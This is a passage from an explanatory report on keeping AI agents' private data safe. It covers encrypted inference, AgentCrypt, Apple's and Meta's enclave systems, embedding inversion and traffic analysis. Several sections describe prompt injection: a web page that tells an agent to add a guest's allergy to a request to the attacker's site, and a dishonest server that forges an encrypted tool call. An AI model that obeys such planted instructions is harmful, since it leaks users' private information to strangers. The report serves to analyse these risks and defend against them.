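These systems usually assume the server is "honest but curious", meaning that it runs the agreed computation correctly but tries to learn from whatever it sees. Das and colleagues found that 55 of the 62 systems make this assumption and only four protect against a server that cheats.

A cheating server might make a chatbot display a wrong answer, but an agent's harness may act on that answer. Given how FHE works, a dishonest operator could use the same operations that run the model to build its own encrypted tool call. The call could copy Mike's message into a request to a website the operator controls. The operator could not read the ciphertext, but the user's phone would decrypt it and run what looked like an ordinary tool call, sending the message to that website.

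Preventing this requires both encryption and proof that the server ran the right model on the right input. Fan and colleagues explicitly exclude malicious servers and attacks that exploit side channels, such as timing, from their threat model. They also treat the prompt's length as public.

### The proof stops at the output

Even if engineers made private inference instant and safe against cheating servers, its definition of security would still limit what it could do for an agent.

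Cryptographers define security here by comparing the real protocol with an ideal one, in which a perfectly trusted party collects everyone's inputs, computes the function f and hands each party only its own output. For an adversary that observes a group of parties C, the basic version is

View_C(x) ≈ Sim(x_C, f_C(x))

x stands for all the inputs, x_C for the inputs of the parties in C, and f_C(x) for the outputs they receive. The left side is everything those parties see during the real protocol. Sim, the simulator, is an efficient program that must imitate what they see using only their inputs and outputs. If no efficient test can tell the two apart, the adversary learns nothing from the protocol beyond what the output already reveals. Ma and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for the individual operations in their system, though their simulator also receives some public details, such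 as the size of each operation.

The following example is inferred from this definition, not from an experiment. Let m be the user's private data, including Mike's message, and let z be a web page that the adversary wrote. The function f is the agent's model, which takes both as input and outputs a tool call. The page contains an instruction to add the guests' dietary needs to the address of the next page the model opens. If the model follows the instruction, f(m, z) is a request to the adversary's website containing the words "no Sichuan peppercorn".

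The adversary supplied z and receives f(m, z), so the definition gives the simulator both. Mike's allergy is already in that output, so the simulator can easily imitate a view that contains it. The real and simulated views still match, and the security proof is still correct. The adversary learns the allergy even though the protocol leaks nothing beyond the function's output.

The adversary who wrote the page has in effect chosen which function of the user's data to receive, and can choose another the next time the agent visits. Faster hardware and stronger encryption would not prevent this disclosure, because it would also happen in the ideal world, where a perfectly trusted party runs the same model and outputs the same tool call.

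MPC is meant for computing a function whose output the parties have agreed to share, such as the average of several salaries. They can easily judge whether they are willing to share an average, but a language model is much harder to judge because its output depends on whatever text it has just read. One remedy is to restrict the output. An agent that can only choose one of eight time slots reveals at most three bits of information with each choice, even if a web page has misled it, but it can no longer write an email.

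### AgentCrypt

*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the model will make mistakes or obey an attacker, and uses encryption to control who can read the model's output. The group, at J.P. Morgan AI Research, first posted the work in December 2025. The revised version has three levels.

| Level | What happens to private data | Who can read the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents exchange it as plaintext | Anyone who receives or intercepts it |
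| 2 | A tool encrypts each item before an agent receives it | Only people whom the item's policy authorises |
| 3 | An agent may compute on it, and a security wrapper encrypts the result | Only people authorised for every item used, unless an approved tool sets another policy |

Level 1 gives no privacy and is meant for public information, such as product details. Level 2 uses identity-based encryption, in which any piece of text, such as a job role, can serve as a public key. A central authority gives the matching secret keys to the people entitled to them. Suppose Alice asks for the salary of Aron, who works for her, but an agent fetches by mistake the record of Aaron, who works for someone else. The tool has encrypted that record for Aaron's manager, so Alice receives a ciphertext she cannot decrypt. The same method lets a credit score pass through several agents without any intermediary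 reading it.

Level 3 deals with answers computed from several items. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000 and for Bob's otherwise. She may see either number, but which one she gets would reveal something about Charlie's salary. The wrapper prevents this by encrypting the answer so that only someone authorised for all three salaries can read it. This rule would also block many harmless statistics, so organisations can approve fixed tools, such as one that calculates an average, and give their results a more permissive policy.

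In Level 3, despite its name, the model normally reads plaintext and only its answer is encrypted. Whoever operates the model can therefore see the data unless the organisation adds FHE, an optional step that lets the model compute on encrypted data. The guarantee limits what the people and agents who receive the answer can learn. Under the formal definition, an adversary who controls everything the model outputs must learn no more than they would from an ideal system that releases only authorised data, provided that the wrapper around the model works correctly.

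Karthikeyan and colleagues tested the system on 914 synthetic scenarios based on privacy laws for health, finance and education. The system preserved privacy in all of them, and the agents completed the task correctly in about 84 per cent. Correctness was about 96 per cent in the scenarios about ordinary mistakes, such as picking the wrong database, but works out at about 63 per cent across the 338 that the paper classes as intentional attacks. In the 12 based on real data thefts, the agents never completed the task correctly.

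The perfect privacy score mainly shows that the software worked as designed, because the wrapper encrypts every output whatever the model does. A system that refused every request would also score 100 per cent. The more useful result is that agents could often complete their tasks under these restrictions, and that their failures did not expose data.

AgentCrypt best suits organisations that keep records, such as personnel or patient files, in databases with clear rules about who may see them. Someone has to label every private item before the agents start, and the system stops with an error if a label is missing. Karthikeyan and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can decrypt an answer learns whatever it reveals. They suggest differential privacy to limit this, but consider its use in chats an open problem.

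The dinner example fits this model poorly because Mike's message is free text in a chat and has no label. If the user labelled it as private, the wrapper would encrypt any booking request that drew on it, and the restaurant could not read the request. If the label let the restaurant read it, the restaurant would learn about the allergy, which may be what Mike wants. Someone has to choose the label before AgentCrypt can enforce it.

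## What do hardware enclaves guarantee when the model runs in the cloud?

Computing on ciphertext is still too slow for large models, so Apple and Meta let their servers decrypt user data and rely on hardware to keep everyone else from accessing it. The data is decrypted inside a protected area called an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE). Data centre staff should not be able to access the enclave, and the user's phone should be able to check it before sending any data.

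### Isolation and attestation

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) names two main properties of an enclave, isolation and remote attestation. Isolation means the processor stops other software on the machine, even the software that manages the machine, from reading the enclave's memory. Forough and colleagues compare the main products. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Companies can move an existing service into a protected virtual machine more easily than into SGX, but the user then has to trust more code. NVIDIA extends the protection to the graphics processors that large models need.

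Remote attestation lets a distant phone find out what is running in the enclave. As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic fingerprint of the code. Changing one byte of the code changes the fingerprint. The hardware then signs a report containing the measurement, using a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. The phone checks the signature and looks for the measurement in a public log of approved software. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the rule for accepting a server program B as

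A(B) = VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ L

where m(B) is the program's measurement, L is the log, and ∧ means that both conditions must hold. If they do, the phone encrypts its request to a key that only the attested enclave holds. The phone now knows which program will read the request, but the rule contains no term for what that program does with it.

Most people who use cloud models do not get even this limited protection. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon sell enclaves to cloud customers but do not offer them through their standard interfaces for querying models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any such service. Some smaller providers, such as Tinfoil, run models in enclaves.

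### One request through Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for its phones and computers. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple devices and found that it used PCC even for a task as ordinary as summarising an email, without telling the user. Their analysis and Apple's own account, *Private Cloud Compute*, describe how PCC handles these requests.

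1. The phone proves to an Apple identity service that it may use PCC, and receives a long-lived token. Apple signs the token "blind", without seeing its contents, so it cannot later recognise whose token it is. The phone exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens.
2. A load balancer, which does not know who is asking, offers the phone a small set of servers, or "nodes".
3. The phone checks the nodes' attestations against the public log and encrypts the request so that only those nodes can read it.
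4. The request passes through another company's relay, which can see the phone's internet address but not the content. Apple's gateway receives the encrypted request without the address.
5. The gateway checks a one-time token. A node decrypts the request, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.
6. The node deletes the user's data. It also recycles the memory areas it used from time to time, and each restart destroys the keys to its data disk, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

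Encryption protects the request on its way to the node, but Dittmar and colleagues point out that no cryptographic protocol can make a server delete what it has decrypted. Deletion depends on the node's software. Apple's five requirements for PCC are largely about restricting that software and letting outsiders examine it.

| Requirement | What Apple demands | How PCC tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
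| Stateless computation | The node uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it | Deletion after each response, and new disk keys at each restart |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, so users need not rely on a policy | Components outside the nodes never receive the decryption keys |
| No privileged runtime access | Staff cannot bypass the protections, even during an outage | No remote login or debugging tools, and only pre-approved logs and metrics leave the node |
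| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot go after a chosen user without attacking the system broadly | Blind-signed tokens, the relay, and a choice of nodes that ignores who the user is |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run it | A permanent public log, copies of every production build, and a simulator |

Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a build after entering it in the log, so phones may trust a release before any outsider has seen it. The log still prevents Apple from quietly removing the entry. Apple publishes the builds as binaries, the machine-readable form of a program, and provides source code for only some components. Dittmar and colleagues add that outsiders cannot rebuild the binaries from source to confirm that the two match.

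Their tests confirmed that Apple's devices use the PCC protocol, but the servers did not enforce all of its rules. Some one-time tokens worked up to five times. The servers also accepted one Mac's one-time tokens with another Mac's long-lived token, although Apple's documentation describes a check that the two belong together. Nodes did not validate the long-lived token's signature, although the published source code includes that check.

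None of this let the researchers read anyone's request. But they found that each one-time token comes with a value that can link it to the long-lived token. This affects anonymity because it can reveal which requests belong together. Apple limits the risk by giving all the pieces needed to make that link only to the node that handles the request.

### Apple's move into Google's data centres

Until June 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's chips in data centres Apple controlled. Apple then announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA graphics processors. Google's Titan chip helps verify that the machines start up correctly. Apple chose the new system for its most demanding work, including complex reasoning and tool use by agents. Planning Mike's dinner would be this kind of work.

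The five requirements stayed the same, but Apple could no longer rely on having built the machines itself. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports a talk in which Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, ranked cloud AI services on four levels. Level 0 relies on company policy. Level 1 adds sealed environments that outsiders can audit, and level 2 adds anonymity and public verification. Level 3 also defends against tampered hardware and sophisticated side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing. Apple says enclaves alone do not reach level 3.

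Apple therefore extends its transparency rules to the software outside the enclave on Google's machines. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that Google and Apple engineered an open-source version of this host software. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of all the hardware in the fleet. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation must rely on hardware from at least two independent vendors. According to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone should therefore not be enough to defeat these checks.

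Apple did not claim that all of this was in place at launch. It wrote that the system would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview, and does not appear to have announced since that the set is complete. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) logged a large revision of Apple's PCC security guide on 7 July and another change on 14 August, but classed the July revision as expanded documentation with no substantive change to how PCC operates. Apple (2026) has also published an Ernst & Young report on its controls for provisioning PCC servers, but the report covers May 2025 to April 2026, before Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud.

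The July revision shows how Apple is adapting PCC to agents. The contents page, as ConductAtlas captured it, lists a "PCC Agent" that coordinates tool calls across nodes, and a "Multi-Turn Agent" that keeps a connection open with "bounded cross-request state". In 2024 Apple promised that PCC would not keep user data in any form after returning a response. An agent needs its earlier steps to choose the next one, so either the phone has to resend them each time or the server has to hold them for a while. "Bounded" suggests that Apple now allows the server to hold them within limits.

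The guide also has an entry for "transitive trust", in which one node can check another node's attestation for the phone. This suits tasks that involve many servers, but the phone then depends on the first node to check properly.

### Private Processing and Incognito Chat

Meta's system, Private Processing, combines AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics processors with a relay run by the internet company Fastly. WhatsApp first used it for message summaries and writing help. On 13 May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which extends Private Processing to whole conversations with the Meta AI assistant. These conversations previously reached Meta's servers in readable form.

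In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, the law professors Christakis and Swire (2026) set out Meta's main claims about Incognito Chat. Meta says that nobody, including Meta, can read the conversation, and that when the user leaves, the conversation disappears and the assistant loses its context. It also says that the assistant's web searches are not linked to the user's identity and that users can turn searching off. Meta has announced a future feature called Side Chat, which will let users consult the assistant privately about a WhatsApp conversation with other people.

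The basic design is close to Apple's. In both systems, the phone verifies an attestation, encrypts its request to the enclave and sends it through an outside relay. The two systems differ more in who controls the parts.

| | PCC on Apple's servers | PCC on Google Cloud | Meta's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main processors | Apple | Intel and NVIDIA | AMD and NVIDIA |
| Who runs the data centre | Apple | Google | Meta |
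| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple | Meta |

The security firm NCC Group spent 115 person-days assessing WhatsApp's summary service. According to Christakis and Swire, the firm confirmed from the source code that the service keeps no user data. It also identified a remaining risk in the relay. Fastly knows who is sending a request and Meta holds the encrypted request, so the user's anonymity depends on the two companies not combining what they know.

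### What the measurement leaves out

A correct measurement proves little if something it doesn't cover can change how the program behaves. Trail of Bits found several such cases when it audited WhatsApp's system before launch. It identified 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, and published its account in April 2026.

One flaw was that the system loaded a configuration file after the hardware had taken the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used the file to make the enclave load extra code that copied every message to another server, and the phone would still have received a valid attestation. The measurement also left out tables that describe the machine's hardware to its operating system. The software that manages the virtual machine could have put a fake device in those tables and used it to read messages or keys from memory.

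Other flaws were in how phones checked the attestation. WhatsApp relied on the firmware itself to report how recently AMD's security patches had been applied, so compromised old firmware could be accepted as new. The attestation also was not tied to the current connection, so anyone who broke into an enclave once and stole its keys could have reused its attestation indefinitely on a fake server.

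Meta now restricts what the configuration file can contain and verifies the hardware tables at startup. Phones take the patch level from an AMD-signed certificate, and every attestation includes a random value from the phone's own connection. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly. It left the other eight, which were low-severity or informational, and gave a reason for each. Trail of Bits considers these flaws implementation mistakes, which a careful company can fix, but it expects to see the same mistakes in other enclave systems.

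Apple's system had a comparable weakness, now listed as CVE-2026-20685. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher named Drinor found it in the program that sets up a PCC node at startup. The program unpacked downloaded archives without checking the file names inside them, so a specially written name could make it place a file outside the intended folder, with full administrator rights.

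In Apple's published source code for its cloud nodes, a function that should have validated part of a node's configuration was empty. Drinor used this flaw to redirect the node's telemetry, including data about its AI processing, to an outside server. That undermines Apple's promise that only approved logs and metrics leave a node. The attack requires control over the node's configuration, so the danger comes mainly from someone who already has some access to Apple's setup process.

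Drinor found the flaw using Apple's simulator, and Apple paid a reward of $150,000. Apple's openness worked as intended, and few other cloud companies give outsiders a copy of their server software to attack. But a phone checking the log could not have detected the flaw, because the flawed program was the one Apple had approved.

### What an approved program may do

Even a program without bugs can mishandle data if its developer designed it to. Husain and Nguyen demonstrated this with a small mock-up of a service that sends an iPhone's raw photographs to PCC for processing. They wrote two server programs and entered both in the log of approved software. Both programs processed each photograph and returned it, but one also kept a gradient, the set of numbers a neural network would use to learn from the picture.

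Both programs passed every check on 27 photographs and returned identical files. The second program kept about 48 kilobytes per photograph. Husain and Nguyen used that data to reconstruct, with almost no error, the 64 × 64-pixel version the program had processed.

Husain and Nguyen had approved the leaking program themselves, so it was bound to pass. They did not use Apple's servers and do not claim that Apple trains on these photographs. On the real system, researchers could inspect the binary, and a program would have to get any retained data past Apple's restrictions on storage and outgoing logs. The experiment shows why those restrictions matter, because the phone cannot detect whether an approved program leaks data. They recommend an explicit rule against learning from the data, tight limits on storage and outgoing connections, and independent checks of the program's behaviour.

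Daniel Kahn Gillmor doubts that anyone will do enough of this checking. In an article for the ACLU, the US civil liberties group, he objects that Meta committed only to giving researchers binaries and the source code of "certain components". Binaries are harder to examine than source code, and much of what runs in the enclave is a language model, which is hard to audit even with full access. He also asks who would pay for the work.

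### Someone with access to the machine

Enclaves mainly protect against hostile software. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that their designers meant them to resist an attacker who controls the operating system or the software that manages the virtual machines. Trail of Bits notes that AMD's threat model does not fully cover advanced physical attacks, and Intel's excludes attacks on the memory hardware. Enclave customers therefore rely on the cloud company to guard its data centers.

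Attacks published in 2025 made this a practical concern. According to Gillmor, Battering RAM uses cheap hardware to read memory that AMD's processors are supposed to keep encrypted. TEE.fail, which Christakis and Swire cite as a caution, intercepts traffic between a processor and its memory. It extracted attestation keys from Intel's platform that could also be used to undermine NVIDIA's protection. On AMD machines, it recovered signing keys from software running inside the protected virtual machine, but not AMD's own attestation key, which stays in a separate secure processor.

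Stealing an attestation key is worse than reading one machine's memory because the thief can sign a false report for an ordinary computer. A phone that accepts the report will then encrypt its data to a key the thief holds. In response to the audit, Meta added controls on which processors its system accepts, and it publishes the identities of authorised machines. An attacker who extracts a key from a processor bought elsewhere will therefore find it harder to pass that processor off as one of Meta's.

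Apple includes physical attackers in its threat model. For PCC on its own hardware, it takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, arms a tamper switch and checks the server again at the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple accepts that an attacker might still break into a few nodes, so it tries to prevent the attacker from steering a chosen person's requests to those nodes.

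Agents weaken this last defence. If an attacker controls one node in a thousand and each request goes to a random node, a single request has a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching the attacker. When an agent makes 200 requests in one task, the chance that at least one reaches the attacker is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), and a late request may contain most of the task's history. The attacker still could not choose whose task to see. These figures are only illustrative, and keeping a connection open may confine a task to fewer nodes.

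### Is "operator-blind" good enough?

Portnoy and Klosowski, writing for EFF, contrast enclaves with the mathematical guarantees of end-to-end encryption. With an enclave, the user must instead assume that:

- the chip isolates its memory and its maker keeps the signing keys secret;
- the measurement covers everything that can change the program's behaviour;
- the approved software is honest and free of serious flaws;
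- nobody able to attack the hardware gets access to it;
- the relay and the operator do not pool their information, if the user also wants to be anonymous.

Of the people with access to the hardware, Gillmor worries most about insiders at Meta. E2EE exists so that people do not have to trust the messaging company, but Meta owns the machines that are supposed to keep it out. Meta could come under political or legal pressure to extract a key, and AMD or NVIDIA could be coerced into giving up their own keys. WhatsApp users can compare attestations with an outside log, but they have to request a report first, which Gillmor expects few to do. In his blog post *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, he advises anyone who wants AI in their chats to run it locally.

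Christakis and Swire agree that this is not classical end-to-end encryption. They call it "operator-blind processing" and compare it with an ordinary chatbot, whose operator can read every conversation and is bound only by its terms of service. In an ordinary service, according to Apple's 2024 account, engineers troubleshooting a load balancer may record thousands of requests, an administrator may copy private data while rescuing a failing server, and criminals may steal an administrator's password. An enclave that works as designed closes off all these routine ways in, so someone who wants the data has to attack the hardware or the software.

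The disagreement is partly about what the enclave replaces. Incognito Chat replaces conversations that Meta could read, so its users gain privacy even if a determined insider could still break in. Message summaries start from texts that no server could read, so Gillmor's objection is hard to answer there: the enclave replaces a stronger guarantee with a weaker one. Side Chat would do the same with other people's messages. EFF similarly asks messaging companies not to let AI features automatically lower a conversation's existing security.

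### Outside the enclave

An agent's task also extends beyond the protected area. Forough and colleagues describe a design in which one enclave holds the model, the local memory and the user's credentials, while tools and storage services remain outside. Protecting the model does not automatically protect those services. When Meta AI searches the web from an Incognito Chat, for example, the search company may not learn who is asking, but it still needs the words of the query.

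Apple's guide lists private information retrieval as one way to narrow this gap. It lets a node fetch a record from an outside server without revealing which one. This can work for lookups in a suitable database, but not for booking a table, because the restaurant has to read the booking.

The phone also cannot use attestation to check whose instructions the model is following. If text on a web page causes the model to include Mike's allergy in a request to a stranger's site, the enclave is still running the software that Apple or Meta approved, so the phone's check succeeds.

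## What do an agent's stored memory and network traffic reveal?

An enclave protects data only while a model is working on it. Between tasks, the agent's notes and search index are kept in storage, often on another company's servers. During a task, the agent's requests cross networks where an internet provider or the owner of a Wi-Fi hotspot can observe them. The storage company may hold only lists of numbers, and the internet provider sees only ciphertext, but researchers have recovered private information from both.

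### How an agent finds the right message

A user may have a hundred thousand messages, far more than fit in a context window, so the agent has to pick out the few that matter. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation. Software passes every message through an embedding model, which turns it into a vector (also called an embedding), a list of numbers of fixed length. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, even if they share no words. To search, the agent turns its query into a vector with the same model and looks for the nearest ones. If all vectors have length 1, a common measure of closeness is

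similarity(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Suppose each vector had only two numbers. The query "What can the guests not eat?" becomes (0.6, 0.8), Mike's message about peppercorn becomes (0.8, 0.6), and a message about parking becomes (0.8, −0.6). Mike's message scores 0.96 against the query and the parking message scores 0, so the harness copies the text of Mike's message into the context window.

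Real vectors are much longer. In *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search*, Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues (2026) used a vector of 768 numbers for each of 8.8 million passages. Comparing a query with every vector would be slow, so the software sorts the vectors into clusters beforehand, roughly 3,000 for a store of this size, and searches only the clusters closest to the query.

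### Turning vectors back into text

A database of text embeddings is not safe to hand to someone else, though companies often assume it is because nobody can read a message by looking at 768 numbers. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues showed this in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). Their attack, Vec2Text, reconstructs text from a stolen vector and requires the ability to query the embedding model that produced it. One trained model guesses the text. The attacker embeds the guess, and a second model uses the difference between the result and the stolen vector to correct it. The attacker repeats the embedding and correction up to 50 times.

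The attack recovered 92 per cent of 32-token passages exactly when the vectors came from an open embedding model. For an OpenAI model the figure was 61 per cent, falling to 8 per cent for passages of about 80 tokens. But exact recovery is a demanding test. In short extracts from clinical notes, into which other researchers had inserted invented names, the attack recovered 89 per cent of the full names even though it reproduced only 26 per cent of the extracts exactly.

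*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tests the same attack on newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47 per cent of health-related prompts and 24.5 per cent of general ones. It ran for only five rounds and followed one guess at a time, so these results don't show that newer models are safer. Morris and colleagues' rate drops from 92 to about 41 per cent without the wider search. The health prompts may also have been easy to recover, since many used stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of...".

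An attacker may not need to know which embedding model a company uses. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that different models arrange texts in similar patterns. They used this to translate vectors from an unknown model into the format of a known one, well enough to infer facts such as the topic of an email. Scanned documents are vulnerable too. In *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) rebuilt page images from an index that stores about a thousand vectors per page, and recovered 47 per cent of the words.

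Simple defences have a mixed record. Morris and colleagues found that adding a little random noise cut the reconstruction score to 13 per cent of its original level while search quality fell by only 2 per cent, but they did not test an attacker who had adapted to the noise. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that multiplying all vectors by a secret number does not help, because the attacker can rescale them to length 1. Liu and colleagues stored each page's vectors in random order, which cut word recovery to about 8 per cent, but after training a model to restore the order, they could again match 93.5 per cent of the rebuilt pages to their originals. An index of someone's encrypted chats therefore needs the same protection as the chats.

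### Reading on demand or keeping notes

An agent can look up messages when a task requires them, or it can read them as they arrive and keep notes for later. An agent that keeps notes may already have the note "Mike: no Sichuan peppercorn" when the user asks for help with the dinner. Using the note is faster and can expose less during the task, since the model receives one line instead of a whole conversation.

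But the note is a new record that the messaging app does not protect. If Mike turned on disappearing messages, the app deletes his message from both phones after the time he chose, but the note stays. The app may have no record of the note, so it cannot encrypt or delete it.

Reading on demand can also leave a stored index of vectors. An index is easier to clean up than a written note, because each vector belongs to one message (or part of one) and software can delete the two together. A note such as "Mike is free on Thursdays, avoids Sichuan food and is looking for another job" might draw on three chats over two years. If one of those chats is deleted, the system has to work out which part of the note to delete with it. A thief could also learn from that one line what would otherwise take a search through thousands of messages. Forough and colleagues count a model's weights as another form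 of memory. If a developer fine-tunes the model on a user's data, there is no separate entry to delete.

### Searching a store that stays encrypted

The simplest way to protect an index is to keep it on the user's device. An index of 100,000 messages, with 768 four-byte numbers for each message, takes up about 300 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. Larger archives and memories that a cloud agent needs are usually stored on a server, which cannot compare vectors while they are under ordinary encryption.

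Private search systems get around this in several ways and hide different things. *MESS* (2026), which presents one such system, separates three goals. The stored data should stay hidden from the server, observing a single search should reveal little (the access pattern), and it should be hard for the server to tell whether two searches were the same (the search pattern). Kermarrec and colleagues ran four systems on the same hardware.

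| System | What the server still learns | Slowdown against unencrypted search |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | Which stored items resemble one another, and which clusters each query searches | Almost none |
| EMVP | Which clusters each query searches | 4 times |
| BNTM | Which clusters each query searches | 22 times |
| Tiptoe | Not even the clusters | 190 times, on a smaller store |

SAP only rescales the vectors and adds noise. A server that guesses the embedding model can compare the clusters with public text to label them by topic, then see which topics the user keeps returning to. EMVP and BNTM encrypt the vectors properly, and BNTM also lets the user's device check that the server calculated correctly. Tiptoe hides the choice of cluster by making the server process the entire store for every query, which takes a lot of computation.

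Another approach splits the store between two servers that must not collude, as in multi-party computation. *Spruce* (Hua and Xiao, 2026) reports that a straightforward version takes more than nine minutes and 88 gigabytes of traffic to search a million documents once. Spruce first shrinks each vector to a short string of bits, so the servers only have to count differing bits. The servers then pass a few hundred to two thousand candidates to the user's device, which ranks them and fetches the best ones without revealing which it chose. A search takes 0.21 seconds over 383,000 documents and 2.97 seconds over 5.4 million.

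The two servers see which encrypted entries are on the list, and therefore how many. Spruce uses a fixed cut-off, so a query about something the user often writes about should produce a longer list than one about something rare. Hua and Xiao also found that entries that repeatedly appear together reveal a little about which documents are related.

Private search is far closer to everyday use than private inference. In one test reported in *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026), it added 0.12 to 0.57 seconds to a 5.75-second process of retrieving documents and writing an answer. The search can instead run inside an enclave, but the operator may still see which parts of memory it accesses. *MemTrust* (2026), a design for agent memory inside an enclave, adds decoy lookups to obscure this pattern, which multiplies memory traffic by two to three.

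All of this protects the user only from whoever runs the memory store. Stanley and colleagues note that private memory systems do not cover what an agent then discloses through its tools.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, produces ciphertext that is longer than the plaintext by a small, roughly constant amount. Chatbots make this length more revealing because they stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. An eavesdropper sees packets whose sizes reflect the lengths of the words and whose timing reflects the model's speed.

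In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the sizes and timing of encrypted replies are enough to identify the topic of a conversation. They took 100 ways of asking whether money laundering is legal, sent each one repeatedly to 28 commercial models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the replies' sizes and timing, and tested them on phrasings of the target question that were not in the training data. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100 per cent when a classifier finds every target without a false alarm. The best attack scored at least 98 per cent on 13 of the 28 models, and 71 per cent on the most resistant.

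A government looking for one topic among millions of conversations would have a harder job. McDonald and Bar Or project that, on 17 models, an attacker could identify a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms, even with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every target. The projection is fragile because a single false alarm per 10,000 ordinary conversations would reduce precision from 100 to about 17 per cent (0.2 ÷ 1.2), and an experiment with fewer than 12,000 background questions can hardly rule out an error that rare. However, a real attacker could collect more training data and watch the same person for months.

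McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, but some other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed response. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the attack's score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. The researchers thought this was probably enough to make current attacks impractical. Sending tokens in groups or inserting fake packets also helped, but neither removed the signal.

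### The rhythm of an agent at work

An agent produces a richer traffic pattern than a chatbot because searching the web, waiting for a program to run and downloading a finished image each look different in the traffic. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, trained a classifier to recognise these differences. It identified what an agent was doing with 94 per cent accuracy across five kinds of behaviour, and which of 50 agents a person was using with 87 per cent accuracy. The agents a person chooses can also help reveal their occupation. Using the usage preferences of 49 volunteers, the method ranked the correct occupation in its top three of 12 broad groups 69 per cent of the time.

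Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, studied whole tasks carried out by teams of agents. A classifier identified which of ten types of task a team was doing about 86 per cent of the time from the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model. Given only the timing and order of the exchanges, without their size, it was still right 54 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Padding the packets to disguise their size would therefore not be enough to hide the type of task.

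The conditions favoured the attacker because all the agents used one small model on the researchers' own server, and every task belonged to one of the ten known types. Accuracy fell from 83 to 52 per cent when the agents coordinated differently from those in the training data. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) adds that such methods require a place on the network to capture the traffic and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and that they produce only a probability.

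Even an agent that runs on the user's own computer can reveal what the user asked, because it still has to visit websites. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that visit 70 to 140 sites to answer one question. An internet provider cannot read the pages, but it can usually see the names of the sites. From those names and the timing of the visits, the researchers' model reconstructed prompts that captured more than 73 per cent of the original's purpose and subject matter, by their own measure. The attack still worked when they hid 40 per cent of the visits. Adding decoy searches, or limiting the agent to fewer and more general sites, weakened it by 29 per cent on average.

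A virtual private network (VPN) would hide the site names from the internet provider, but the VPN's operator could then see them. The relays that Apple and Meta use do not by themselves change the packet sizes or timing that someone near the user can observe. Sending equal-sized packets at a constant rate would give strong protection, but it uses extra bandwidth and slows the agent down.

### Leftovers on shared hardware

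While a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token in the graphics processor's memory to avoid recalculating them. These stored results, called the key-value cache, are derived from the user's text and need the same protection. If no enclave covers the graphics processor, the operator can read the cache during a task and has to clear it afterwards so that the next customer's program cannot read it.

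Some providers also reuse cached results when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. Agents benefit greatly because they resend their history with every request. But the faster answer also reveals that a prompt matched the cache. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier research in which an attacker on the same server sent guesses and timed the replies to find out what other people had typed. Providers can prevent this by giving each user a separate cache, but they then have to process text that many users share again for each user.

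## What leaks when the agent acts?

Even if the agent's memory store is secure, its network traffic reveals nothing and its model runs on a computer that nobody can inspect, an agent planning the business dinner for six still has to tell the restaurant the time and the number of guests. The model's searches, bookings and invitations determine what other people learn. The model may disclose too much because it misjudges what the task requires, or because a stranger has planted instructions in something it reads.

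### The dinner, step by step

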